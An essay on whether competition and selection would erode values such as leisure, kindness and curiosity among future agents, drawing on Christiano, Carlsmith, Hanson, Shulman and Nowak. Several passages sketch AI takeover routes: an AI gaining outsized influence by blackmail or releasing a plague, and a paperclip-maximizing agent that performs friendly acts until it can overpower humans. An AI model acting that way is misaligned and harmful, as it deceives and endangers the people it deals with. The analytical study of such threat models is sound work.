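In Christiano's example, an AI with its own aims controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups and each group copies whatever the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves the AI with 1%. Real majorities can often do better than this by stopping the minority outright. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

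One reason an AI could gain more than its share of influence over the future is that people want other things. If an AI with 1% of the resources spends them all on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of theirs, it spends 1 unit against their 9.9 and ends up with about 9% of the influence. Another reason is blackmail. A minority with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99% can't make the same threat because they would be destroying what they want to keep. Humans are also fragile. An AI that works for us has to keep us alive, while one that wants paperclips can release a plague.

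In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith is sure that humans can't compete as workers in the long run, but he thinks our values might compete anyway. Someone who hires a guard to protect her children doesn't have to fight well herself, because the guard's labour serves her purpose. In the same way, very capable machines might earn money and fight wars on behalf of people who could do neither. He worries, though, that some purposes could be a handicap even with the best guards available.

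Carlsmith gives several examples of how an agent's values could affect its ability to compete. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal when its rival won't. The most effective strategy might involve tyranny or a great deal of suffering, which a good agent would see as bad and its rival wouldn't. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, which reassures some people, but Carlsmith considers a hundred years a small sample for judging every possible political arrangement. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. An agent that doesn't stop to think may move faster than one that does, even if it would be horrified by its own behaviour on reflection.

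### A galaxy for one per cent

Carlsmith worries most about the failure caused by agents he calls "locusts", a label he admits is biasing. In his example, they burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

Suppose that a fleet of Ben's successors and a fleet of locusts set out together along the same chain of galaxies. Ben's fleet travels at 90% of the speed of light. The locusts burn everything they reach, which lets them travel at 90.9%. They get to a galaxy 100 million light-years away about 1.1 million years before Ben's fleet, which finds that galaxy and every other one along the way already burned. Ben could match the locusts' speed by burning galaxies too, but strategy stealing fails here because he would be burning the places where he meant to put the happy people.

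The result depends heavily on the route. If the fleets had set out in opposite directions through empty space, the locusts' 1% speed advantage would have brought them only about 3% more volume (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). Ben would have kept nearly everything on his own side.

Ben and a paperclip maximizer could end such a race with an enforceable treaty against burning galaxies, since both would gain from it. Carlsmith points out that locusts have no reason to sign one, and he thinks offering to cooperate with them makes about as much sense as offering to cooperate with a leopard. An arms race with them would be just as hard to stop, since they would love the weapons.

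Ada has the same problem as Ben, because a burnt galaxy holds no copies of her. If she can stay in front only by burning every galaxy she reaches, she ends up with a fleet and no copies in the galaxies behind it. So if burning is the winning strategy, pure replicators lose along with everyone else, and selection ends up favouring agents that want even less than they do.

The danger also depends on whether a galaxy is easier to hold than to seize. If it is, Ben's successors can keep whatever they reach first. Carlsmith says people constantly tell him that defenders will have the advantage in space, and he is amazed by their confidence. One commenter on the talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That estimate is rough, since it assumes that the future loses all its value if attackers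 have the advantage and none if they don't. Good defences wouldn't protect the galaxies that locusts reached first. The commenter also worried that a race to launch probes would penalize anyone who wanted time to reflect.

It is also uncertain whether the winners would be agents. An audience member asked whether locusts would need to be intelligent, since the most efficient method might be to start a mindless blight in each galaxy and move on. Carlsmith granted that a blight might do well as long as nothing smarter challenged it, but he thinks competitors that have to fight one another and solve new problems would eventually need intelligence.

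### When the means become the end

Besides the extreme case of burning galaxies, Carlsmith mentions a milder pressure that he thinks could act on many kinds of agent at once. Power and resources are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent that starts to want them for their own sake may gain an advantage. He doesn't explain why, but at least one plausible mechanism involves preserving a purpose over many generations.

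Ben's plan needs successors who expand as fast as anyone and who also remember that the expansion is for the sake of happy people. Competition preserves the first trait, because successors who neglect expansion soon make up a negligible share of the population, but nothing preserves the second. Suppose one in a thousand of Ben's successors in each generation forgets about the happy people and goes on expanding out of habit. The forgetful ones do just as well as the others, so after 700 generations about half of his lineage has forgotten, and after 10,000 only about one successor in 22,000 remembers.

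Ben can prevent this by checking every successor, but if checking slows his growth even slightly, he becomes the slower type in the earlier formula and his lineage dwindles. Carlsmith lists this among the failures of strategy stealing, because an agent that doesn't care what its children value can skip the effort of checking.

Software should make checking much easier, since a computer can compare an emulation with its copy using very little computation. But competition also favours better designs. Once Ben builds successors that think faster or in new ways, he can't compare them with himself line by line, and has to work out whether a very different mind still wants what he wants.

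Ada has this problem too. She wants copies of herself, and an improved successor may not count as one. If she insists on exact copies, she will lose to rivals who upgrade. If she accepts upgrades, she has to check that they are still enough like her, and her successors may forget that they were meant to be copies. An agent avoids this check if it accepts any successor that goes on to have successors of its own. That aim is looser than a pure replicator's, and drift might not produce even that. It might instead produce agents with many different odd purposes who all think they should expand first.

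### Hunger, sex and status

Evolution has turned means into ends before, which is why we want food for its own sake and not for the descendants it leads to. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why we didn't evolve to want offspring alone. They answer that evolutionary history and individual experience provide different information. Over many generations, animals that liked food left more descendants, so an inborn liking for food reflects far more experience than any one animal could gather. But an animal can't be born knowing where today's food is, though it can find out. An animal that is born wanting food and decides for itself how to get it uses both kinds of information.

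An animal that wanted only offspring would find it very hard to learn the value of food from scratch. Suppose that a poor diet reduces the average number of offspring from 3 to 2.85. The number also varies a lot by luck. If it varies about as much as random counts usually do, detecting the difference with any confidence would take roughly a thousand lifetimes on each diet. Selection can favour the better diet without any animal detecting the difference, because across a species the animals that eat badly leave slightly fewer descendants on average.

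Slides for *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* compare natural selection to an employer and the individual to an employee. Selection determines what the individual wants, and the individual picks whichever action promises the most of it. Which action leaves the most offspring depends on facts about the world that neither side has full information about. When the two sides have different information, the best set of wants doesn't weight each thing purely by its effect on reproduction, and the slides conclude that we sacrifice offspring for other goods. An employer has similar reasons to pay a salesman a commission on each sale. Paying him based on the company's profits in twenty years would match the employer's interest more closely, but he has no idea how to affect them.

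In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) had already shown that a creature could do well without any thought of descendants. The paper considers a bandit problem, in which someone faces several gambling machines and can learn how well each one pays only by trying it. If a creature's liking for each outcome reflects the offspring that outcome tends to produce, a simple rule of thumb lets it adapt quickly to any odds without beliefs about probabilities. If nuts lead to twice as many offspring as berries, it has to like nuts twice as much, but it needn't know why. Conversely, any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must lead the creature to choose as if it had exactly those likings.

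Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, extends the evolutionary approach to patience, risk and the concern with status. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, examines Robson's scenarios and objects that they ignore insights from other evolutionary theories, which would give a somewhat different picture of how people behave. Their dispute is about how well humans fit the model of an agent with fixed wants and flexible choices. The point about information still holds, because even a creature made of loosely connected habits could inherit a taste for food, though it could never have learned to value food for its effect on offspring.

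Better-informed minds may not need separate desires for the things that help them reproduce. An emulation that wanted only descendants could read the records of a million lives and learn that skipping maintenance shortens them. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why humans have so many separate desires, accepts that a mind could in principle want only to reproduce and work out everything else from there. The lessons of ancestral history that our instincts contain would become ordinary knowledge, which the mind would use when relevant. Evolution never built such a mind because it doesn't design minds the way a programmer would.

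Still, missing information isn't the only reason to have separate wants. Working out how every action affects one's distant descendants takes time, and a mind that did this before dodging a falling rock could be killed. Inborn wants also protect against bad reasoning. If a clever but mistaken argument convinced an emulation that she didn't need backups, a strong fear of being deleted might save her. So a very well-informed mind might keep many appetites that it could in theory do without, and it might be hard to say whether it wanted them for their own sake or treated them as useful habits.

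### Would a plain wish for descendants win?

In a 2021 post, Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He thinks humans have unusually general brains but have never put their values in general terms, which leaves us with "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". In varied and changing environments, he argues, a simple abstract goal should be a better guide than a set of appetites. Appetites that suited old conditions can go badly wrong in new ones, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket, while someone who wants descendants can work out what would now produce them.

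He thinks the prediction holds for biological and artificial descendants alike, and that politics won't prevent it. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who are good at pleasing mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at influencing the government. It also doesn't matter much if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, since selection would then favour teams that value the reproduction of the team and its members. He treats it as a detail whether all kinds of descendants would count equally, though the choice between exact copies and altered successors depends on it.

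Hanson's argument gives a good reason to think that a clear wish for descendants would beat a muddle of appetites, but much less reason to think that it would beat a clear wish for something else. Ben clearly wants there to be happy people in ten thousand years. He knows that he needs successors to get them, and at each step he does what Ada would do. Hanson claims only that evolved beliefs and values should lead to roughly the same behaviour as wanting descendants, within the environments where selection took place. Ben's aim meets that condition as long as he puts off acting on it.

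Hanson has an answer for when Ben stops reinvesting and starts spending on happy people. Suppose someone builds a useful bridge, and doing so leaves her with fewer descendants. Civilization gets a bridge, but later generations contain fewer people like her, and so fewer people who build bridges. Hanson asks whether civilization is really better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. If Ben spends while Ada continues to reinvest, his share of the future shrinks in the same way.

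So Ben needs a time when it is safe to spend his resources. That time comes if competition ends, for instance because every reachable star has an owner and defenders have the advantage. He could then fill his share with happy people, while Ada filled hers with copies. If competition never ends, Ben has the same reason to wait every year, and he may wait forever. His world would then look like Ada's, even though selection had never changed what he wanted. The longer he waited, the more chances his successors would have to forget what he had wanted the resources for.

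AI systems are an early case of minds that are easy to copy, but for now people mostly decide which ones to copy. A company runs more copies of a system that customers like and retires one that they don't. Farmers choose which cows to breed in a similar way, so a cow that wanted calves would have no more of them than other cows. An AI system that wanted copies of itself would likewise gain little from wanting them, and might be copied less if its developers noticed. This kind of selection doesn't guarantee good values, however. Carlsmith notes that clicks are easier to measure than goodness, and so may be easier to train a system to pursue. Christiano considers the difficulty of giving AI systems the aims we want to be the most important way that strategy stealing could fail. If AI systems came to pay for their own hardware and design their own successors, their values would start to affect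 how many of them there were, and they would be in the same position as Ada and Ben.

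## Whether cooperation would survive, and in what form

Ada, the emulation who wants only copies of herself, would still have reasons to help others. Trade would make her richer, and a team of her copies could finish work that no single copy could. So competition would eliminate leisure, but it would keep the kinds of cooperation that leave more of the helper's type behind. These include some startling self-sacrifice but exclude much of what we call kindness.

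### When helping spreads

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who bears a cost *c* so that another individual receives a benefit *b*. A defector incurs no cost and provides no benefit. Costs and benefits are measured in fitness, so a benefit means more offspring and needn't feel good to anyone. The standardized mind-modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario could be excellent cooperators in this sense, even though their society would contain nobody to enjoy the results.

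Suppose 101 agents meet at random, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit to provide its partner with 3. If 51 of them cooperate, each cooperator receives an average of 3 × 50/100 = 1.5 per round and gives up 1, for a net gain of 0.5. Each defector receives 3 × 51/100 = 1.53 and gives up nothing. Defectors gain 1.03 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so cooperators dwindle until none are left. This leaves the population worse off, since agents would average 2 each if all cooperated and get nothing if all defected. For cooperation to last, something has to direct help towards other cooperators. Nowak describes five ways this can happen and gives a rule for each.

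Kin selection is one way cooperation could survive. Help can spread if *r* > *c/b*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene by descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, it has to exceed 1/3, so selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. At the same cost, selection would favour helping a cousin only if the benefit were more than 8.

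Another is direct reciprocity, which works between strangers who keep meeting. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps at the first meeting and then does whatever the other agent did last time. If the probability of another meeting after each one is *w*, the pair meets 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. When *w* is 1/2, they meet twice, and two tit-for-tat players get (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 each. A cheat who takes a tit-for-tat player's help and never returns it gets 3 once and then nothing. When *w* is only 1/4, the tit-for-tat players get about 2.7 each, so the cheat does better. The two strategies do equally well when *w* is 1/3, and in general tit-for-tat does better when *w* > *c/b*.

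Under tit-for-tat, one mistaken refusal can set off a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes a more generous version that has a probability of 1 − *c/b* of helping an agent who has just refused, which is 2/3 in this example. So selection can favour some forgiveness.

Reputation can replace repeated meetings if the chance of knowing how someone has treated others exceeds *c/b*, again 1/3. Cooperators can also survive by clustering if each agent has fewer than *b/c* neighbours on average, here three. Competition between groups can also sustain cooperation, because cooperative groups grow faster and split more often. This works if *b/c* > 1 + *n/m*, where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* the number of groups. With our numbers, if groups could have up to 20 members, there would have to be more than ten groups.

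The conditions allow plenty of cooperation beyond the family. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) notes that kinship predicts who helps whom in most studies of human networks, but that people's cooperative ties extend well beyond their relatives.

Nowak doesn't discuss emulations, but his kinship rule can be applied to them. An exact copy shares everything with the original, so relatedness is 1 and the rule becomes *b* > *c*. Helping can therefore spread among exact copies whenever the recipient gains more than the helper gives up. For example, a tendency for Ada to give up 100 units so that another Ada gains 101 could spread, even if the two never met again and nobody was watching.

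### Copies that die for one another

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, thinks emulations could take this much further than animals have. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would be so productive that they could dominate an unregulated market.

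Much of the advantage comes from being willing to be deleted. People do their best work in the small part of the day when they are rested and interested. An emulation's owner could save the emulation's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. But this method requires enormous numbers of short-lived workers, and workers who cared about their own survival would rather escape.

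Deletion would also speed up learning. A superorganism could teach the same lesson to a million copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, even if most of the changes caused mental illness. Shulman considers these cumulative gains more important than the one-off gain from always working at one's best.

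Trust would also be easy to establish. A group could test one saved copy exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting its software, and then run as many copies as it liked. Copies gradually change with experience, but they could agree to be deleted after a set time, before their loyalties drifted. Such a group could also keep a valuable worker's wages up by limiting how many copies it made of her, without relying on patents or courts.

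Shulman thinks people could reach this attitude by several routes. Some think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so a copy made last night would do as well as waking up tomorrow. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, like a soldier who dies for her country. He adds that even an emulation who cares only about her own future selves, and not about copies made alongside her, would want her successors to care about one another. If she becomes two people and cares equally about both, she does best if they also care equally about each other.

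The same selection process that strips agents of leisure also favors superorganisms. If wages have fallen to the cost of running an emulation, a superorganism with even a modest productivity advantage can outbid everyone else for hardware, and self-concerned emulations who live on their wages can't afford to keep running.

Hanson doubts that the process would go so far. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that most of the gains are available through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before her creation that she will start with certain resources and that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings among one's own copies would take little extra effort. Shared values are hard to maintain. Copies who adapt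 to different jobs diverge, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. If the group keeps deleting them to stop this, it loses their innovations.

Hanson also cites the record of successful species and organizations, which often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Values are more unified within one animal's brain than across its family or species, and within a firm than across a nation. Evolution has already selected strongly for loyalty to teams, so further changes in that direction would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He accepts that large numbers of copies of one well-trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason to expect this to spread much beyond the jobs they do.

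Hanson's objection is strongest where a court can enforce contracts and weaker where none can, as between hostile states. But both he and Shulman expect cooperation to survive. Hanson's emulations cooperate as self-interested business partners, and Shulman's cooperate as parts of a larger agent. Anyone who hopes that our descendants will remain separate people with their own lives should probably hope that Hanson is right.

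### What if everyone did that?

Willingness to help is a kind of behaviour, and selection among emulations might also act on the wants behind it. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which wants would prevail if agents met in pairs and the payoffs from their choices determined how fast each type spread. The agents are rational, but none can see what another wants, which economists call incomplete information. The wants that prove stable have the form

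u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here *x* is what the agent does, *y* is what her partner does, and π is her resulting fitness payoff. The first term represents self-interest. The second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, so it leads her to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality.

Alger and Weibull show that selection favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, which is how often an agent of a rare new type meets its own type minus how often ordinary agents meet the new type. If everyone meets at random, the index is 0 and selfishness is stable. For siblings who each take their values from one parent or the other, it is 1/2. The result holds because agents with this κ already do what would be best for a rare newcomer among them, so a newcomer can at most do as well as they do.

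One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. Agents with κ up to 1/4 always defect, and those with κ of 2/3 or more always cooperate. Siblings, whose κ is 1/2, cooperate two-thirds of the time.

For exact copies, the natural guess is an index of 1, so that each copy does whatever would be best if all of them did it. The paper doesn't discuss exact copies, and one of its formulas suggests the guess needs a condition. Suppose that new values appear in one group of *n* members and affect μ of them on average, and that members deal with one another a fraction *p* of the time. The index is then

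σ = (μ − 1)/(n − 1) · p

In the paper's illustration, a teacher changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of the students later choose a classmate as a business partner. The index is about 0.2.

Suppose a clan of 100 Adas deal only with one another. If Ada's values change before she is copied, all 100 have the new values and the index is 99/99 = 1. If one Ada's values change after copying, none of the other 99 share them and the index is 0/99 = 0. She gains by taking the cooperators' help and giving none. If the clan makes its next generation by copying whoever has earned the most, it will copy her, and the cheating will spread.

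Shulman's practice of deleting copies and starting again from a tested template would prevent this, because a copy that went bad would leave no successors. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists five marks of a superorganism: low heritable variation within the group, a common fate, good communication, unity of action, and ways to settle conflicts in the collective's favour. A clan that kept returning to one template would have very little heritable variation. Animals similarly limit variation among their cells by starting each new body from a single cell, though a line of cells can still begin to multiply at the body's expense, which is cancer.

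A preference like this is certainly more than selfishness, since a fully moral Ada will give up her own payoff for a better result across all the Adas. But an Ada who was a pure replicator, and knew that the other Adas would reason as she did, would make the same choice, because if she cheats, they all cheat, and there will be fewer Adas. The stability result concerns what agents do, and two types that always act alike get the same payoff, so selection can't favor one motive over the other, as with the choice between Ada and Ben.

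A fully moral agent would behave differently from a pure replicator if she kept her principle outside the clan. She would cooperate even with a stranger who was certain to cheat her, because cooperation is what would be best if both did it, whereas a pure replicator wouldn't. But selection wouldn't preserve so general a principle. Alger and Weibull expect an agent to have a separate degree of morality for each kind of dealing, so the same person may be highly moral with her family and quite selfish in a market. An Ada with a κ of 1 towards other Adas and 0 towards everyone else would be hard to distinguish from a replicator. If she valued fair dealing among Adas for its own sake, she wouldn't strictly be a pure replicator, but nobody outside the clan would benefit.

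The assumption that wants are private could also fail, since emulations may be able to let others inspect their software. Alger and Weibull note that when agents know one another's preferences, selection often favours wants that depart from maximizing one's own payoff. Altruism can benefit the altruist if others can see it and respond to it. Spite can also help, since people may give way to someone they know will take revenge whatever the consequences. Their model also doesn't let agents choose their partners, though being visibly trustworthy would presumably help an emulation find good ones.

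### Who gets left out

None of Nowak's rules gives an agent a reason to help someone who is unrelated to her, unable to repay her and unnoticed by anyone else. Direct reciprocity requires both sides to be able to help. We also give to charities that will never give to us, which Nowak explains by reputation, since people who help tend to receive help. Reputation might therefore protect the weak to some extent. But a replicator choosing a business partner mostly wants to know how a candidate treats business partners. If she can treat partners and beggars differently, he learns very little from how she treats beggars.

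Carlsmith thinks there may be a little truth in the hope that love and friendship might survive because cooperation is advantageous, but he objects that "People aren't nice to the weak". Biological humans could be among the weak, since he expects them to be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers. They might still own property that others wanted to trade for, but once it ran out, the emulations would gain nothing from feeding them.

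Even exact copies can't count on help when they become weak. Suppose one Ada is worn out, and a unit of computing time spent on her recovery would let her do 2 units of extra work. Under the kinship rule, helping her is worthwhile. But if the same unit could run a fresh Ada who does 5 units of work, the clan does better to delete the tired one and start the fresh one. A relatedness of 1 makes the clan generous towards its type, but it helps an individual Ada only when that is the best way to produce more Adas.

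Cooperation inside a group can also make the group more dangerous to outsiders. In the group-selection model that Nowak describes, defectors always outbreed cooperators within a mixed group. Cooperation survives because cooperative groups displace others, with one group going extinct whenever another splits in two. Alger and Weibull similarly find that if agents can recognize who belongs to which group, and new values arise in one group at a time, the stable values include some degree of morality toward an agent's own group and none toward other groups. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (2023) applies Nowak's mechanisms to tumours, whose cells can help one another while they destroy the body they live in.

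Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers, each able to wipe out the other in a surprise attack but only by losing 90% of its own people in the retaliation. A population of self-concerned individuals would be horrified, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would regard the losses as ordinary deletion on a larger scale. If it could double its numbers every month, it would be back to full strength in less than four months, and it would own whatever was left of its rival. The willingness to die for one another that makes its members cooperate so well would also remove one of the main deterrents to attacking.

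The same trait could also help to keep the peace. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of both. Each side would let the teams into its territory, where they would work inside a program that both sides could check. The teams would send only short public messages and regularly be reset to their saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home. He thinks such arrangements might eventually produce a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could end the competition that threatens everyone's values, but it could also make a tyranny permanent.

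Replicators would sign such a treaty to stop wasting resources that could go into multiplying, but not to stop a race to multiply. Suppose that two lineages share a planet that can support 1,000 copies at subsistence, and that a war would destroy enough resources to support 300 of them. Under a peace treaty, each lineage could have 500 copies instead of 350, so both would sign. Now suppose that someone proposes limiting each lineage to 250 copies, so that everyone has time for music. The two music-loving teams of emulations bidding for a contract would have welcomed a deal like that, but each replicator lineage would lose half its copies and gain nothing it wants. Agents with locust-like values might not sign even the peace treaty if they enjoyed the war.

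### Helping and caring

Someone who visits a sick friend may be doing it because the friend once helped her and will probably do so again. If each visit is worth three times as much to the friend as the visitor gives up to make it, then by Nowak's rule the visits make sense as long as the chance of another meeting is above 1/3. If the illness turns out to be fatal and the chance falls below 1/3, the rule implies that the visits should stop, but most of us would say that a person who stopped then had never really been a friend.

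Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, separates two abilities that usually go together in humans. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), he uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into a similar state, and "sympathy" for being pleased when the other person is pleased and hurt when they are hurt. He suggests that sympathy evolved from empathy in a short step, perhaps beginning with parents and children or with siblings, since in ancestral conditions what relatives wanted usually had something to do with their reproductive success. It then extended to allies. A vampire bat that shares blood with its partners earns favours of one kind, but an animal that winces whenever its friends wince will help them in many ways and avoid angering them, without having to work out each time what they need.

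Yudkowsky argues that a different sort of mind could do without both. An artificial agent that wanted to predict a human could build a separate model of that human, as it would model the weather, without needing to feel anything. If it wanted paperclips and wasn't yet strong enough to take what it needed, it would study which actions made people well disposed towards it and perform them, which might include smiling. He says we would look to such an agent like "a useful machine with levers on it".

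Such agents could still be reliable up to a point. Yudkowsky thinks we might make treaties with unsympathetic aliens, and that they might keep them for fear of reprisal. One commenter on the essay argued that a paperclip maximizer too weak to overpower us would be as useful to us as a human trading partner. Another replied that it would turn on us as soon as it could overpower us. Both may be right, because the agent's good behaviour depends on the balance of power. Better law enforcement would make it safer, but it still wouldn't care about us.

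This difference matters for the replicator future because all the cooperation that would survive under Nowak's rules and the superorganism argument could be help given as a means. An Ada who gives her life for the other Adas is sincere, because she wants there to be more Adas and isn't hoping for a reward. But she cares how they feel only insofar as it affects how many there will be. Whether such a world deserves any approval depends partly on whether we admire cooperation itself or the concern that usually motivates it.

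Care might also survive, for reasons unrelated to whether it is good. Emulations begin as copies of human brains, so they would start with human sympathy, and someone would have to remove it or select against it. Sympathy also saves calculation, which matters when an agent must decide quickly whether to help. If emulations could inspect one another's minds, partners might prefer someone who would find betrayal painful to someone who had merely calculated that it wasn't in their own interest. But a contract that made betrayal impossible would work just as well, and a mind that can predict others directly may be able to get the same benefits from a method that uses fewer resources than sympathy.

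Human sympathy is also wasteful from a replicator's point of view. Yudkowsky suspects that it is on by default, so that we wince at a photograph of a dead child from either side of a war. An emulation who sympathised only with her own clan and her trading partners would keep most of the benefits of sympathy without using resources on strangers, so selection would favour her over emulations who felt for everyone. Her sympathy might have to shrink further if her clan became a superorganism, because a worker who got upset whenever the clan deleted a copy would get less done.

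## Whether curiosity and play would survive, and in what form

An agent that wants only copies of itself still has a reason to investigate things, because it might find a better way to make copies. Competition would therefore keep some exploration going among our descendants, at least while there was something useful left to find. It is much less clear that competition would preserve the curiosity that leads people to read about extinct animals, or the games they play at weekends.

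### When trying something new pays

Suppose Ada has a method that makes one copy of her per round. She also has an untested method with a 20% chance of making two copies every round and an 80% chance of making none. The new method makes 0.4 copies a round on average, so she would refuse it if she had to pick one method for good. But she can try it for one round and go back to the old one if it fails. With n rounds left, the old method makes n copies. If she tries the new one, she makes 2n copies with probability 0.2 and n − 1 with probability 0.8, for an average of

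0.2 × 2n + 0.8 × (n − 1) = 1.2n − 0.8

In this example, the replicator expects to make more copies by trying the new method only if more than four rounds remain. With ten rounds left, she expects 11.2 copies if she tries it and 10 if she doesn't. With three rounds left, she expects 2.8 if she tries it and 3 if she doesn't, so she doesn't try it and never finds out whether it works.

After one trial, Ada knows which method is better and uses it in every remaining round. If the worse method failed in some strange and beautiful way, she would look into why only if she thought the answer might help her make copies.

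Copying makes experiments much easier to justify. In a group of a thousand Adas, one can test the new method and tell the others. The tester gives up 0.6 copies on average during the trial, and from the next round on, the clan expects to gain 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 copies a round. The test is worth running even with only two rounds left. So a clan of replicators might investigate many questions that a single worker would leave alone. But only one Ada in a thousand explores in this example, and only for one round, so nearly all the others could spend their whole lives repeating what a few testers had found.

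### Simulations of evolved curiosity

Ada explores because she has worked out the odds, but animals seem to explore because they like it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. They conclude that evolution probably built in the taste for exploring, contrary to an old theory that animals learn it because exploring has led them to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. The taste for exploring also doesn't fade when the food stops coming, as a learned taste does.

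To see why evolution might do this, the same researchers ran simulations with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number the program receives in each situation, according to a rule called the reward function. The researchers measured fitness separately, over the program's whole lifetime, and tried thousands of reward functions to see which produced the fittest programs.

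Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed a program in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised its fitness and drinking did not, but the program couldn't eat when it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they compared, all those that beat the best one that rewarded only eating also gave a hungry program less reward when it was thirsty. Fitness peaked when this penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value worked well. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the programs were rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

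In another experiment, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the program opened a closed box and ate at the very next step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the program's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that half could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes from the start, by giving a hungry program −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Programs with this reward function spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, which the researchers compare to play, and they could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Programs rewarded only for eating still had to learn what the boxes were for. Here too, some reward functions went too far, and their programs opened boxes even more but didn't stop to eat.

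In the later paper's other experiment, which gave the clearest result, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached its square. Whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward function could give weight to eating and to actions the bird hadn't recently taken in that place.

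| What the reward function favoured | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and actions not taken recently (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating did far worse than one that wandered at random. Its picture of the world led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it kept getting stuck. A strong liking for novelty got it moving again. The fittest bird cared nearly seven times as much about doing something new as about eating.

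These programs didn't reproduce, since a computer scored each reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, built a setting closer to natural selection. Their agents inherit reward functions, and agents that maintain their energy live longer and have more children. But Singh and colleagues point out that their own argument requires only that some reward functions do better than others, however the search for them works.

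### Learners with fewer limits

The bird needed its love of novelty because it could not remember which corridors it had just visited. It registered only where it was, whether it was hungry and whether it was standing on a worm. A bird that remembered its last few moves would know that the next worm was in one of the other two corridors, and a reward for eating would be enough to make it check one and then the other.

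Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of such rewards is to make up for the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the same idea to programs that people design. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they claim that a program can serve its designer's goal better if it is given a somewhat different goal of its own. According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, searching for such goals might be particularly useful when there are many different environments, when the environment changes, or when the learner doesn't live long.

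If a learner had no such limits, the argument would reverse. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it wanted only to maximize its expected number of descendants than if it also valued things like eating and sex. The same should be true of curiosity. With three rounds left, an Ada who enjoyed trying new methods might try the untested one and lose 0.2 copies on average, a loss that an Ada who only calculated would avoid.

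Emulations would escape some of these limits. A short life would matter less for a lineage that saves its memories, because it never has to start learning from scratch. The lineage would also need much less practice. In the box experiment, every program had to spend thousands of steps opening boxes for itself, but a clan could have one Ada do it and then copy her. Play of this kind would then take up a tiny part of the clan's time.

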